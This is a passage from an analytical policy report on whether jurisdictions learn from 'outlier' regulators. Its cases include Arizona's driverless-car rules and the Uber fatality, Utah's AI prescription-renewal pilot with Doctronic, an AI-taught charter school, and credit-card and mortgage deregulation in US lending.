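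Visible victims also mattered, because people whose pictures Grok had altered could show reporters and ministers what had happened to them. Much military work is classified, so a comparable scandal there would need a leak. But backlash restrained the outlier only where it had something to lose. Indonesia, Britain and the EU could cut X off from users, while no government in Europe had anything that Clearview wanted.

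None of the four cases is a good example of firms learning from an outlier's results. The big firms left the police face recognition market without waiting to find out whether Clearview solved crimes or led to wrongful arrests. The developers who dropped their military bans cited China, not the results of the first military uses. OpenAI came closest in 2022, when it cited evidence for opening DALL-E 2 to everyone, but that evidence came from its own users, not Stability's.

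## US states as test sites: driverless cars, AI prescriptions and an AI-taught school

State officials have more reason than companies to wait for an outlier's results. A state loses little business while its officials read another state's reports, and they can ask their counterparts there what went wrong. Three cases show whether they do wait. Arizona opened its roads to driverless cars, Utah let software renew prescriptions, and Arizona approved a publicly funded school where AI teaches the lessons.

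### Driverless cars in Arizona

In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order telling Arizona's agencies to take any steps needed to support the testing of self-driving cars on public roads. Nevada and California had already passed laws allowing tests, in 2011 and 2012, but Arizona asked unusually little of companies. Unlike California, it did not require a special permit for test cars, crash reports, or a yearly count of how often a human had to take over from the computer.

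In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without California's testing permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a human sat ready at the wheel. The state revoked the registrations of the 16 cars within days, and Uber sent them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads". The permit cost only $150 and about 20 companies already had one, so the fee is very unlikely to have been Uber's reason for not getting one.

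In 2017, without waiting to see Arizona's results, Texas, Georgia, Tennessee and North Carolina passed laws allowing cars to run with nobody at the wheel, before any company had offered the public a driverless taxi service. Ducey allowed driverless cars in Arizona on 1 March 2018, provided that companies stated in writing that their cars could obey traffic law and stop safely if something failed.

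On the night of 18 March an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's human operator was streaming a television show on a phone. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later, and Uber closed its Arizona programme that May.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving. The board mostly blamed the operator, but also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight. It recommended that states require companies to get a safety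 plan approved before testing.

Other states could use this result, but Arizona's order had done nothing to produce it. Without a federal investigation, other governors would have known that a car had killed someone but little about why.

The good results came later, from a different company, Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human at the wheel by September 2025. They had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80% fewer crashes causing any injury.

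Waymo chose the comparison, but outsiders can check part of it because a federal order has required companies to report their crashes since 2021. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

Deaths are harder to measure because they are rare. RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it killed no more people per mile than human drivers. A one-year state trial could not have shown this. The injury figures are much stronger evidence, and they took about five years of public service to accumulate.

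About half the states now expressly allow cars to operate without a driver. Waymo's driverless cars look much safer than human drivers, but the states that allowed driverless cars in 2017 couldn't have known that, and the same permission would have covered Uber's car as well as Waymo's. A few have since added conditions, including Texas, which passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to get state authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially.

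California also kept its driverless car industry despite its strict rules. In October 2023 the state suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road. Waymo stayed, and by 2025 it ran more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area than in Phoenix. A taxi company has to operate where its passengers are, so the threat to move to Arizona was weaker than it had seemed in 2016, when Uber was only testing.

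### Utah's three phases

Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that Utah's AI office intended to publish results from its trial with Doctronic so that other states and federal regulators could use them.

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the label of an old prescription. Doctronic's software checks the label against Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions, and then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. If nothing looks wrong, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the request to a doctor. The software can renew about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances.

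*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out three phases in which doctors supervise the software progressively less. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. In phase two, the software sends renewals for the next 1,000 patients straight to the pharmacy, and doctors review all of them afterwards. In phase three, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month.

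The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum the software must reach. Utah set firmer terms for a second company, Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's software must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

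The evidence before the launch was thin. When Axios asked for numbers, a state spokesperson passed on Doctronic's figure that its recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The figure probably comes from the study that Doctronic attached to its application, in which the software's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations and its leading diagnosis matched theirs in 81%. The patients had new complaints, so the study didn't test whether the software could tell that a long-standing prescription was no longer safe. Perrone notes that company scientists wrote the study and that no one independent had reviewed it.

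### The first five months

Utah published its first results in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report them as percentages, which are easier to follow as counts out of 100 requests.

| What happened | Out of 100 requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 72 |
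| First doctor agreed | About 66 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor thought renewal appropriate | About 4 |
| Neither doctor thought renewal appropriate on the information given | About 2 |
| Software passed the request to a doctor | 28 |
| Doctor agreed that this was necessary | About 19 |
| Doctor thought the software too cautious | About 9 |

The first doctors therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and the figure rose to 97% after a second review. Second doctors looked at the renewals that a colleague had questioned, which could only raise the figure, and neither account mentions anyone rechecking the approved ones. If second doctors had questioned 5% of the approved renewals, the share that both doctors accepted would have been about 86%.

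The second doctors mostly overruled the first, which suggests that doctors often disagree about renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, uses this point in the software's favour, since the reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. Comparing the software with doctors in this way is reasonable, but neither 91% nor 97% would be enough for Legion to pass its first phase.

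All the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the software had collected. A doctor reading a summary can't tell that the software didn't ask about a recent hospital stay. Agreement between doctors and software is also only an indirect measure of whether patients' health suffered. By about the third month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, though outside testers who tried to trick the software had found possible weaknesses.

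Neither news account gives the number of cases behind the percentages, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. As a rough guess, the figures probably rest on a few hundred requests, because Doctronic was still in phase one in late April, and that phase was then meant to cover 250 patients. The founders had told Fortune (2026) in January that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the service in its first year.

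If the sample was 250 requests, the software recommended about 180 renewals, and the 91% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A sample of that size is large enough to judge agreement but far too small to find rare harms. If one renewal in 1,000 seriously injured a patient, a trial of 250 renewals would have a 78% chance of including no such injury.

The state has since made phase one longer. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now stays in phase one until the software has handled 250 prescriptions in that group. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. The chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 1,000 renewals would then fall to about 11%.

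### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board called for a halt in April 2026, arguing that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because a doctor has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks could spend months or years on the wrong treatment. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

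The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the trial at any time. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and suggested that writing such a letter outside a public meeting went against the purpose of the state's open-meetings law. They invited the board to review the data with them.

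The state was right that patients in phase one faced little extra risk. The board's objection applies mainly to phases two and three, when the software acts before a doctor checks its decisions, but the board was reasonable to object before those phases began. The board's complaint that nobody had consulted it is harder to answer, because Utah had signed the agreement in October 2025, more than two months before the launch.

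The objections soon changed the trial. On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published a memo on whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' full medical records. The pharmacy record the software uses shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not failing kidneys, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, or a pregnancy, any of which could make a familiar drug dangerous. The office conceded that such gaps matter most in treating chronic disease, which the trial covers.

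It nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment. It argued mainly that ordinary renewals often involve no better information. Doctors covering for a colleague approve refills in bulk, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. A strict requirement could also shut out many of the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no regular primary care provider. The comparison with pharmacists is weaker than its other arguments, because an emergency refill is a stopgap and, as the memo notes, a pharmacist may know the patient.

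The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding screening questions and regular doctor's visits for people on blood thinners. It objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees. The state has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list, and now forbids companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

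A state that had copied Utah's agreement in January would have copied the heart drug too, and might have let Doctronic keep its liability waiver. A state that follows another learns to avoid such problems only by waiting. Utah found these two within four months, largely because its critics complained in public.

Utah has also improved how it evaluates its AI trials. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, found no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own findings. By summer the state had published the five-month figures, begun an independent review and formed a working group with the medical board. In October, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that new trials would have outside evaluators.

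### More companies, different safeguards

Utah approved other trials before Doctronic's had finished. The state's FAQ and ASCO AI in Oncology describe four trials besides Doctronic's, three of which are also in the table. In the fourth, Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans for women.

| Company | What the software does | Doctor approves beforehand | Doctor reviews afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
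| Doctronic | Renews about 190 common drugs | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then a monthly sample |
| Nolla Health | Issues first prescriptions for acne creams | First 100 patients | 500 patients, checked daily, then a weekly sample |
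| August AI | Renews routine prescriptions | Every renewal in the first phase | Lighter checks once it meets its benchmarks |

August AI and Expect Fitness had not started by early October. Nolla's trial, which began in September, runs until 5 October 2027.

Nolla has the shortest period of advance checking, though its software starts patients on treatments, which the state's FAQ describes as carrying more clinical responsibility than renewing them. But a wrong acne cream does much less damage than a wrong blood thinner, and the software can choose only from approved treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations before the trial, which is again a company's figure about its own product.

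In January, Utah reassured people that Doctronic's software would not issue new prescriptions. In September, it let Nolla issue them. Doctronic was still in phase one in midsummer, so the state had seen little or no evidence of how software performs without a doctor's prior approval. The expansion does have some respectable support. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on, and the state's slides mention about 40 proposals for further trials.

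### Who is following Utah?

Lawmakers in other states took up the Cicero Institute's model bill without waiting for Utah's results. Perrone reports that Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies. Their programmes could admit a product like Doctronic's, but that would not show that officials there had studied Utah's programme.

Doctronic has held talks with Arizona's regulators, who may be the better test. If they approve a trial, their terms will show what they learned. A regulator who had read Utah's May memo would leave flecainide off the list and ask for the stricter liability terms, while one who mainly feared losing Doctronic to Texas would be more likely to accept whatever the company offered.

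Doctronic chose Utah partly because the state had the "most mature AI sandbox" and welcomed new technology, co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare. He also praised Utah for being data-driven. Companies that are confident in their product may look for a regulator whose approval other states will respect, which is a more benign form of forum shopping than Uber's.

Federal regulators have so far left this to the states. The Food and Drug Administration told Perrone that it had authorised no AI chatbots, but it has signalled that it won't intervene much. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for its permission. The Next Web (2026) argued in April that clean results from Utah would matter to every state considering whether to follow, but doubted that a state commerce office running a one-year trial with a young company was the right body to produce them.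 The independent review would partly address that doubt if the reviewers can see patients' later medical records as well as Doctronic's own records.

### An AI-taught school

In December 2024 Arizona's charter board voted four to three to approve Unbound Academy, an online school based on the model of Alpha School, a chain of private schools that began in Texas. Alpha wanted to run charter schools, which receive public money but are run by private organisations under a state licence. Its pupils spend two hours a day on academic lessons taught by AI software, while adults called guides provide motivation and emotional support.

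The Texas Tribune, which investigated Alpha with ProPublica, verified applications in Arizona, Arkansas, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. Only Arizona approved Alpha's application. Officials in all six states worried about what would happen to teachers, and many doubted that two hours was enough. At least two boards objected that Alpha's co-founder MacKenzie Price and her husband would help oversee a charter that paid their companies. In Utah, Alpha's leaders admitted that they hadn't checked the state's curriculum standards before applying.

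Utah, the outlier in allowing AI prescriptions, refused an AI-taught school that Arizona accepted. A state's general enthusiasm for AI doesn't predict very well what it will permit, perhaps because different officials decide. Utah's AI office exists partly to find rules worth waiving, while a charter board is supposed to reject weak schools.

The boards that refused can't have been judging Arizona's results, because there weren't any yet. Utah and North Carolina were already raising doubts in the late summer of 2024, before Arizona voted. Each board judged its own application. Price said in March 2026 that Alpha had applied in at least ten states, and with that many applications it needed only one unusually optimistic board. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, although the risk fell mainly on the pupils who enrolled in Arizona. If one of the four members who voted yes had voted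 no, none of the six states would have approved Alpha.

In its application, Alpha forecast that 65% of pupils would be proficient in English and 60% in mathematics at the end of the first year. Preliminary state test results showed 28% proficient in English and 10% in mathematics. Across Arizona in recent years, about 40% of pupils have been proficient in English and about a third in mathematics.

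Those figures don't prove the teaching was bad. Some pupils may have been far behind when they enrolled, and a school's first year is often its worst. A fair test would compare each pupil's progress with similar pupils' progress elsewhere, but the Arizona education department would not give reporters the underlying scores. Still, Alpha knew it was recruiting pupils for a new online school when it made the forecast, which was part of its case for a licence.

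The result was also consistent with an earlier one at Texas Preparatory, an Austin charter school where Alpha had run its software. The school was already in trouble, and the state later closed it. An Alpha leader told Texas officials in May 2025 that the share of the school's pupils passing state exams had risen from a minority to 50–60%. In the state's published scores, the share passing at the lowest level rose from 19% to 21%, while the share working at grade level fell from 10% to zero.

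### Growth without results

In the summer of 2025, the Texas State Board of Education rejected Alpha's charter application, although the board is largely conservative and had approved most charter applications over the past decade. A year later, Alpha had more than 30 private campuses in Texas, roughly four times as many as before, and most of them had joined the state's new voucher programme, which pays private school fees with public money.

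Legislators had put the state comptroller, who manages Texas's finances, in charge of vouchers. The comptroller checks that a school operates in Texas, is accredited, has been open for at least two years and gives an annual standardised test. The test results don't affect the school's place in the programme. When reporters asked about the education board's concerns, the programme's spokesman, Travis Pillow, said, "That wasn't relevant," and that his office's job was to apply the law.

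After the Texas office responsible for judging schools turned Alpha down, it got public money through a different state office. Price and her husband had also given more than $2 million to Texas politicians and committees that helped pass or oversee the voucher programme. The donations may have helped create the programme, but the four criteria are enough to explain how Alpha got in, since a private school without such donors would also meet them.

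Julie Pickren, an education board member who had voted for the charter, thanked Alpha for "not giving up" because she thinks its individual lessons could help pupils in struggling districts. Supporters of vouchers can argue that parents will judge a school better than a board can, and will withdraw their children if it fails. Parents could judge better if they could see how Alpha's pupils had done, but private schools don't have to publish their data, and several education researchers told the reporters that Alpha had released too little to support its claims.

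Arizona had little to do with this growth. Alpha expanded through private schools, which needed no charter, and the Texas comptroller would have admitted it regardless of how Arizona's pupils scored.

### Who measured, who published and who read

| | Driverless cars | AI prescriptions | AI-taught school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured | Federal crash investigators, Waymo, an insurer | Doctronic's own doctors, with an independent review under way | The state, through its usual tests |
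| Who published | The federal government and Waymo | Utah | Reporters, before the official release |
| Time from approval to first useful results | About four years for the fatal crash, ten for the best safety data | About seven months | About a year and a half |
| What others did before then | Several states copied the permission | Legislators introduced bills | Five states refused, one of them letting the school in by another route |

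In the 50-state example, the whole gain came from states that waited for the trial's result. Among these cases, driverless cars come closest to the row where states copy before the result arrives, although copying early seems to have turned out well. Utah's trial could still fit the row where states wait.

Independent measurement matters more than the amount of data. Waymo has the most data, but Arizona's school tests were better in one respect, because Alpha couldn't choose the questions or mark the answers. Those tests existed before Alpha applied and would have measured any school. Similarly, the federal agency that investigated the crash had been examining accidents for decades. Both the tests and the investigation produced results that embarrassed the company involved and that it could not have kept private for long. The outliers' own arrangements have done worse. Arizona's driverless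 order required no data, and Utah relied on Doctronic's doctors until outsiders objected.

Useful results don't help if the next official has no duty to consider them. A charter board must decide whether the model works, so it will be interested in Arizona's scores, and Alpha will have to explain them in any future application. The Texas comptroller would have to admit the school regardless of the scores.

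## Lending: what happened when one lender or state accepted what others refused

Utah's trial of AI prescriptions covers only patients in Utah, but American law lets a bank charge people in other states the interest that its home state allows. Lending therefore shows what happens when an outlier's decision affects people who had no say in it, and the records go back more than 40 years.

### The Marquette ruling

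Many American states used to cap the interest on consumer loans through usury laws. In the 1970s the cap on credit card interest was usually 18% a year, though Minnesota's was 12%. Consumer groups and trade unions fought to keep these laws because they saw the price of credit as part of the cost of living (Vanatta 2015, *Citibank, Credit Cards, and the Local Politics of National Consumer Finance, 1968–1991*).

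Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis began issuing credit cards in 1968 and found it couldn't make a profit at 12% interest. It added a $10 annual fee, which drove away 40% of its cardholders but made the business profitable. Then the First National Bank of Omaha began offering cards to Minnesotans at the higher rates that Nebraska allowed, and Marquette sued to stop it.

Under the National Bank Act of 1864, a national bank follows the interest rules of the state where it is "located". *Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis v. First of Omaha Service Corp* (1978) concerned the meaning of that word. The Omaha bank approved and collected its loans in Nebraska, but its customers used their cards in Minnesota shops. The U.S. Supreme Court's unanimous opinion, written by Justice William Brennan, placed the bank in Nebraska regardless of where its customers were. Lawyers call the result *interest-rate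 exportation*. The most permissive state gains the most from this home-state rule.

Minnesota's union federation had objected that a Minnesota consumer group "has no voice in the legislatures of other states". Brennan answered that Congress could change the law. In 1980 Congress instead gave state-chartered banks a similar power, but it let states opt out. Colorado did so in 2023.

### Citibank moves to South Dakota

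The ruling might have mattered only in the Midwest if Citibank, in New York, had not been losing money. In 1977 it had mailed card applications across the country, and four million people accepted. According to Visa figures for June 1978 that Vanatta reports, the average bank took in $19 a year on every $100 that cardholders owed. It spent $7.70 on processing and $7 on borrowing the money, and lost $1.70 to fraud and default, which left $2.60. If the cost of borrowing rose from $7 to $10 and nothing else changed, the bank would lose 40 cents. Citibank's borrowing cost rose from about 6% to 9% within a year, and by late 1979 banks were paying 15.5% to borrow from one another overnight. New York's legislators would not raise the state's interest rate cap.

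Citibank therefore looked for another state for its card business. It needed one with a high interest-rate cap or none and a legislature still in session. It also needed an invitation, because federal law barred a banking group from entering a new state without one. Its lawyers narrowed the list to Missouri and South Dakota. Missouri's bankers, still angry that Citibank had poached their cardholders, blocked a move there.

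A post on Notice & Comment, a Yale blog about regulation, describes Citibank as shopping its plan around until South Dakota won the auction. But in Vanatta's account, South Dakota's own bankers had asked the state to exempt them from its interest rate cap because high interest rates had made local loans unprofitable, and legislators agreed before they knew of Citibank's interest. The state became an outlier to solve a problem at home. It sought business from elsewhere only in its second step, in March 1980, when legislators voted 97 to 3 to let an out-of-state bank open a single office in a place where it was unlikely to take customers from local banks. Citibank opened in an industrial park by the Sioux Falls airport.

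South Dakota had protected its own bankers from competition with Citibank, a newcomer to the state, while Citibank lent to customers in other states. In 1983 South Dakota also let banks own insurance companies, provided that they sold the insurance outside the state. When Citibank tried to use this law, the Federal Reserve intervened and accused the state of putting jobs ahead of the soundness of the national banking system.

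In the earlier example of 50 states, the state that went first bore the harm of a bad trial. South Dakota, by contrast, gained jobs and taxes at once, while borrowers in other states paid the higher rates. Citibank raised its cardholders' rates as its first step after the move, according to the trade publication PaymentsJournal.

### Forty-four states in three years

Delaware passed a nearly identical law within a year of Citibank's announcement. By 1983, 44 states had loosened or removed their caps. The Chicago Fed's *Small States Teach a Big Banking Lesson* (1988) followed seven of the states, five of them in the bank's region.

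| State | Cap on card interest | Growth in card loans, 1980–87 | Bank jobs, 1980–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | Removed in 1980 | 207,876% | Up 75% |
| Delaware | Removed in 1981 | 24,375% | Up 347% |
| Illinois | Removed in 1981 | 36% | Down by about 2,000 |
| Indiana | Raised from 18% to 21% in 1982 | 215% | Up 1.5% |
| Iowa | Removed in 1984 | 319% | Down |
| Michigan | Kept at 18% | 110% | Down 4.2% |
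| Wisconsin | Kept at 18% | 106% | Up 4.6% |
| United States | | 243% | Up 6.7% |

The figures in the first two rows are so large because both states started with almost no card business. By 1987 they had captured half of the national increase in card lending, and Delaware's income tax revenue from banks had risen from $2.4 million to $39.5 million.

The states that followed did much less well. Illinois and Iowa removed their caps and still lost bank jobs, while Wisconsin kept its cap and gained some. Iowa's card loans grew, but a good deal of that growth was due to a bank that had moved its national card processing to Des Moines in 1981, three years before the state removed its cap. Mergers were also changing bank employment everywhere, so a comparison of seven states can't isolate the effect of removing a cap. But the followers were plainly trying to keep the bank business they had more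 than to attract new business. At least one large Iowa bank had said it would seriously consider moving its card operations if legislators refused to remove the cap.

This is the clearest case so far of competitive pressure spreading a permissive rule. A state that kept its interest-rate cap lost bank jobs, and the cap no longer protected its residents from rates set elsewhere. Michigan's large banks set up subsidiaries in Ohio and Delaware and could lend from there. In the payoff table for a race, a firm that refuses at least does nothing wrong itself, but Michigan's legislators could not keep high-interest cards out of their state.

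Legislators arguably learned from the outliers, but their evidence was about the wrong outcome. The Chicago Fed counted loans, jobs and taxes, and gave no figures for what borrowers paid or how many fell behind. Its advice to legislators mentions consumer protection only at the end, as something to weigh against the possible consequences for the financial industry.

South Dakota soon came under the same pressure. In 1991 its legislators worried that Nevada or Delaware might offer Citibank lower taxes, though the bank had not threatened to leave. They cut the tax on bank income above $500 million, a level only Citibank was approaching, even as the state raised other taxes that year. Card companies remain important there, and Gigafact (2025) lists three of them among the 15 largest employers in Sioux Falls.

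### Easier credit helped some borrowers and hurt others

The best evidence that borrowers gained comes from *Entrepreneurial Finance, Credit Cards, and Race* (2012), by Aaron Chatterji and Robert Seamans. Because states removed their caps at different times, Chatterji and Seamans could test whether easier access to credit cards led more people to start working for themselves. It did, especially for Black Americans and in states with a history of racial discrimination. A Black founder whom a local loan officer would have turned away could buy inventory with a card from a bank whose staff had never met them. On this evidence, the caps had protected some people from expensive debt but kept others from starting businesses, and Citibank's move gave the second group credit that their own state's banks had not.

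The case that borrowers were harmed rests on rising debt and bankruptcy. Americans' revolving debt, most of it on cards, doubled every five years from 1980 to 1995 and passed $1 trillion in 2008. Vanatta argues that the end of interest-rate caps helped make this possible, because banks could lend for long periods without fear that their costs would rise while the limit on interest stayed fixed. In a 1998 paper for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, Diane Ellis linked the removal of caps to cards being issued to less creditworthy borrowers and to the long rise in personal bankruptcies.

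These findings are weaker than Chatterji and Seamans's, because national totals also rose with prices, incomes and the spread of cards into ordinary shopping. Both sets of findings can be true, since lenders who can charge more will accept riskier customers, some of whom start businesses and some of whom go bankrupt. People who had chosen to carry a card had nearly all of the direct gains and losses.

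### How new mortgage lenders changed the old ones

Mortgage losses were much more widespread. *Subprime* mortgages, which go to people with poor or short credit records, rose from 9% of American mortgage lending in 2000 to 20% in 2006. In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (2009), Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven tested whether established lenders became less choosy when new ones arrived.

Federal law requires most mortgage lenders in cities to report each application and whether they refused it. The three economists used more than 50 million of these reports, from 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. For each area and year, they calculated incumbents' refusal rate and newcomers' share of all applications. They compared each area with itself over time, allowing for house prices, incomes, unemployment, population, and the numbers of lenders and applications.

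In the subprime market, incumbents' refusal rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower when newcomers' share of applications was ten points higher. Incumbents refused roughly 51 of every 100 subprime applicants on average, so one or two more people in each hundred got a loan. Among prime lenders, who serve people with good credit, the drop was only about 0.2 points and barely distinguishable from zero. Across all lenders combined, there was no clear effect.

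Dell'Ariccia and colleagues conclude that newcomers "forced" local lenders to lower their standards. Newcomers were a little more permissive, refusing about 47% of subprime applicants, and could borrow at 2.7%, against 2.9% for local lenders. Their effect was modest, since they took about 8% of subprime applications in an average area and year, which implies a fall of 1.2 percentage points in local lenders' refusal rate. The general boom mattered more, since a typical increase in applications (one standard deviation) went with a fall of 4 points.

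Refusals might also have fallen because better borrowers were applying. To check this, the economists used about five million applications from 2000 to estimate which kinds of applicant lenders turned down, then predicted refusals for later years. In areas where applications grew fastest, subprime lenders refused fewer people than predicted. But the reports contain no credit scores, and the economists describe this check for the boom in applications, not for the arrival of new lenders. The abstract of the journal version, *Credit booms and lending standards* (2012), emphasizes growing demand for loans and does not mention new lenders entering the market. There is therefore stronger evidence that lending standards fell in the boom than that outliers lowered them.

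The losses reached people who had never taken out a risky mortgage, because lenders no longer kept most of the risk. In an average metropolitan area, they sold 46% of their loans within a year. A lender that has sold a loan loses little if the borrower stops paying, and lenders refused a smaller share of subprime applications in areas where they sold more of their loans. Until 2003, refusal rates were 1.2 percentage points lower where the share of loans sold was 10 points higher. From 2004, they were 2.3 points lower for the same difference in sales.

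Investors and banks around the world bought these loans, usually bundled into bonds. When house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, the buyers took losses and banks cut lending to businesses unconnected to housing. Homes whose owners had paid on time lost value as lenders sold foreclosed houses nearby. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, and taxpayers put money into failing banks. In 2010 Congress required mortgage lenders to check that a borrower could afford the loan. The third view predicts this public reaction, but it came only after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

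### State and federal examiners at the same banks

Washington Mutual, the sixth-largest American bank, failed in September 2008. Two of its regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC, had disagreed about how to deal with it, and a congressional inquiry put much of the blame on the resulting delay. If JPMorgan Chase had not bought what was left of the bank, the failure would have emptied the national deposit insurance fund.

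It is hard to tell from cases like this whether lenient supervisors make banks weaker or weak banks seek out lenient supervisors. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a fixed inspection schedule. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 for smaller ones. Because the schedule is set in advance, federal examiners don't come more often when a bank is in trouble. Both groups rate banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure) under the same rules.

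Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades between 1996 and 2010, and state examiners made the other 38%. State examiners gave most of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. When it was the federal examiners' turn, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans, but their lending did not grow more slowly. So the tougher examiners seem to have made banks safer without reducing credit, at least in the short run.

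State examiners were most lenient where the local economy was weakest. A one-standard-deviation increase in a state's unemployment widened the gap between state and federal examiners' ratings by about 50%. Agarwal and colleagues think state officials were trying to protect local jobs and credit. The gap was smaller in states that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners. The researchers found no sign that examiners were lenient in the hope of getting a job at a bank.

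A state can have good reason to delay closing a weak bank even when the country would be better off if it acted at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that closing the bank now costs the state 30 in lost jobs and credit, and costs the national insurance fund 20. If the state waits, there is an even chance that the bank recovers and costs nobody anything. Otherwise it fails later, costing the state 30 and the fund 100. Waiting has an expected cost of 15 for the state, compared with 30 for closing now. For the country as a whole, waiting costs 65 and closing costs 50. A state official who waits is therefore too lenient, despite having judged the risks correctly.

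States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and their banks were slower to repay the federal bailout. In the same data, each standard deviation of extra generosity in a bank's state ratings was associated with about a 40% higher chance of serious trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues concede that this does not prove leniency caused the failures, because lenient examiners were not randomly assigned to states. However, the harm they describe falls on an insurance fund that banks in every state pay into.

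### Banks that choose their regulator

American banks can also change supervisors. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, counted 2,298 switches among the three federal bank regulators between 1977 and 2003. More than 10% of banks switched at least once. Most regulators charge fees, so they can lose revenue when a bank leaves. When JPMorgan Chase took a national charter in 2004, New York State's banking department lost 27% of its revenue. Banking is therefore among the industries where one would most expect forum shopping and a race to the bottom.

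Rosen found little sign of one. After switching regulators, a bank's profits rose or stayed the same and its risk of failure did not rise, although it tended to hold less capital. The gains were clearest after 1992, when switching was most common. Rosen's earlier paper, *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003), suggests why a bank might benefit. Some examiners want what Rosen calls a quiet life, so they discourage changes that would make a bank harder to inspect, even useful ones. A bank with a good new idea can leave them for a regulator who understands it. This is the first view's case for variety, applied to regulators instead of states.

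The result offers only limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, the sample ends in 2003, before the years in which lax supervision did the most damage. Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched regulators to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 and had to sell itself to Bank of America the following year. Second, Rosen compares banks that switched regulators with banks that didn't. If every regulator relaxed a little for fear of losing fees, both groups would be treated more leniently and the comparison would miss the change.

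Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in the 2010 reforms. Rosen's evidence does not suggest that the whole system was a race to the bottom, but the evidence from Agarwal and colleagues gives good reason to expect some regulators to be too lenient.

### Upstart and the no-action letter

Lenders have long been cautious about judging borrowers by where they studied, because a borrower's school can stand in for race, and federal law forbids racial discrimination in lending. Upstart, a California company founded in 2012, built software that considers education and work history alongside the usual credit record. In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, issued its first *no-action letter* to Upstart. In such a letter, the agency's staff say they do not intend to take enforcement action over a particular practice.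 In return, Upstart agreed to test its model for discrimination and share the results.

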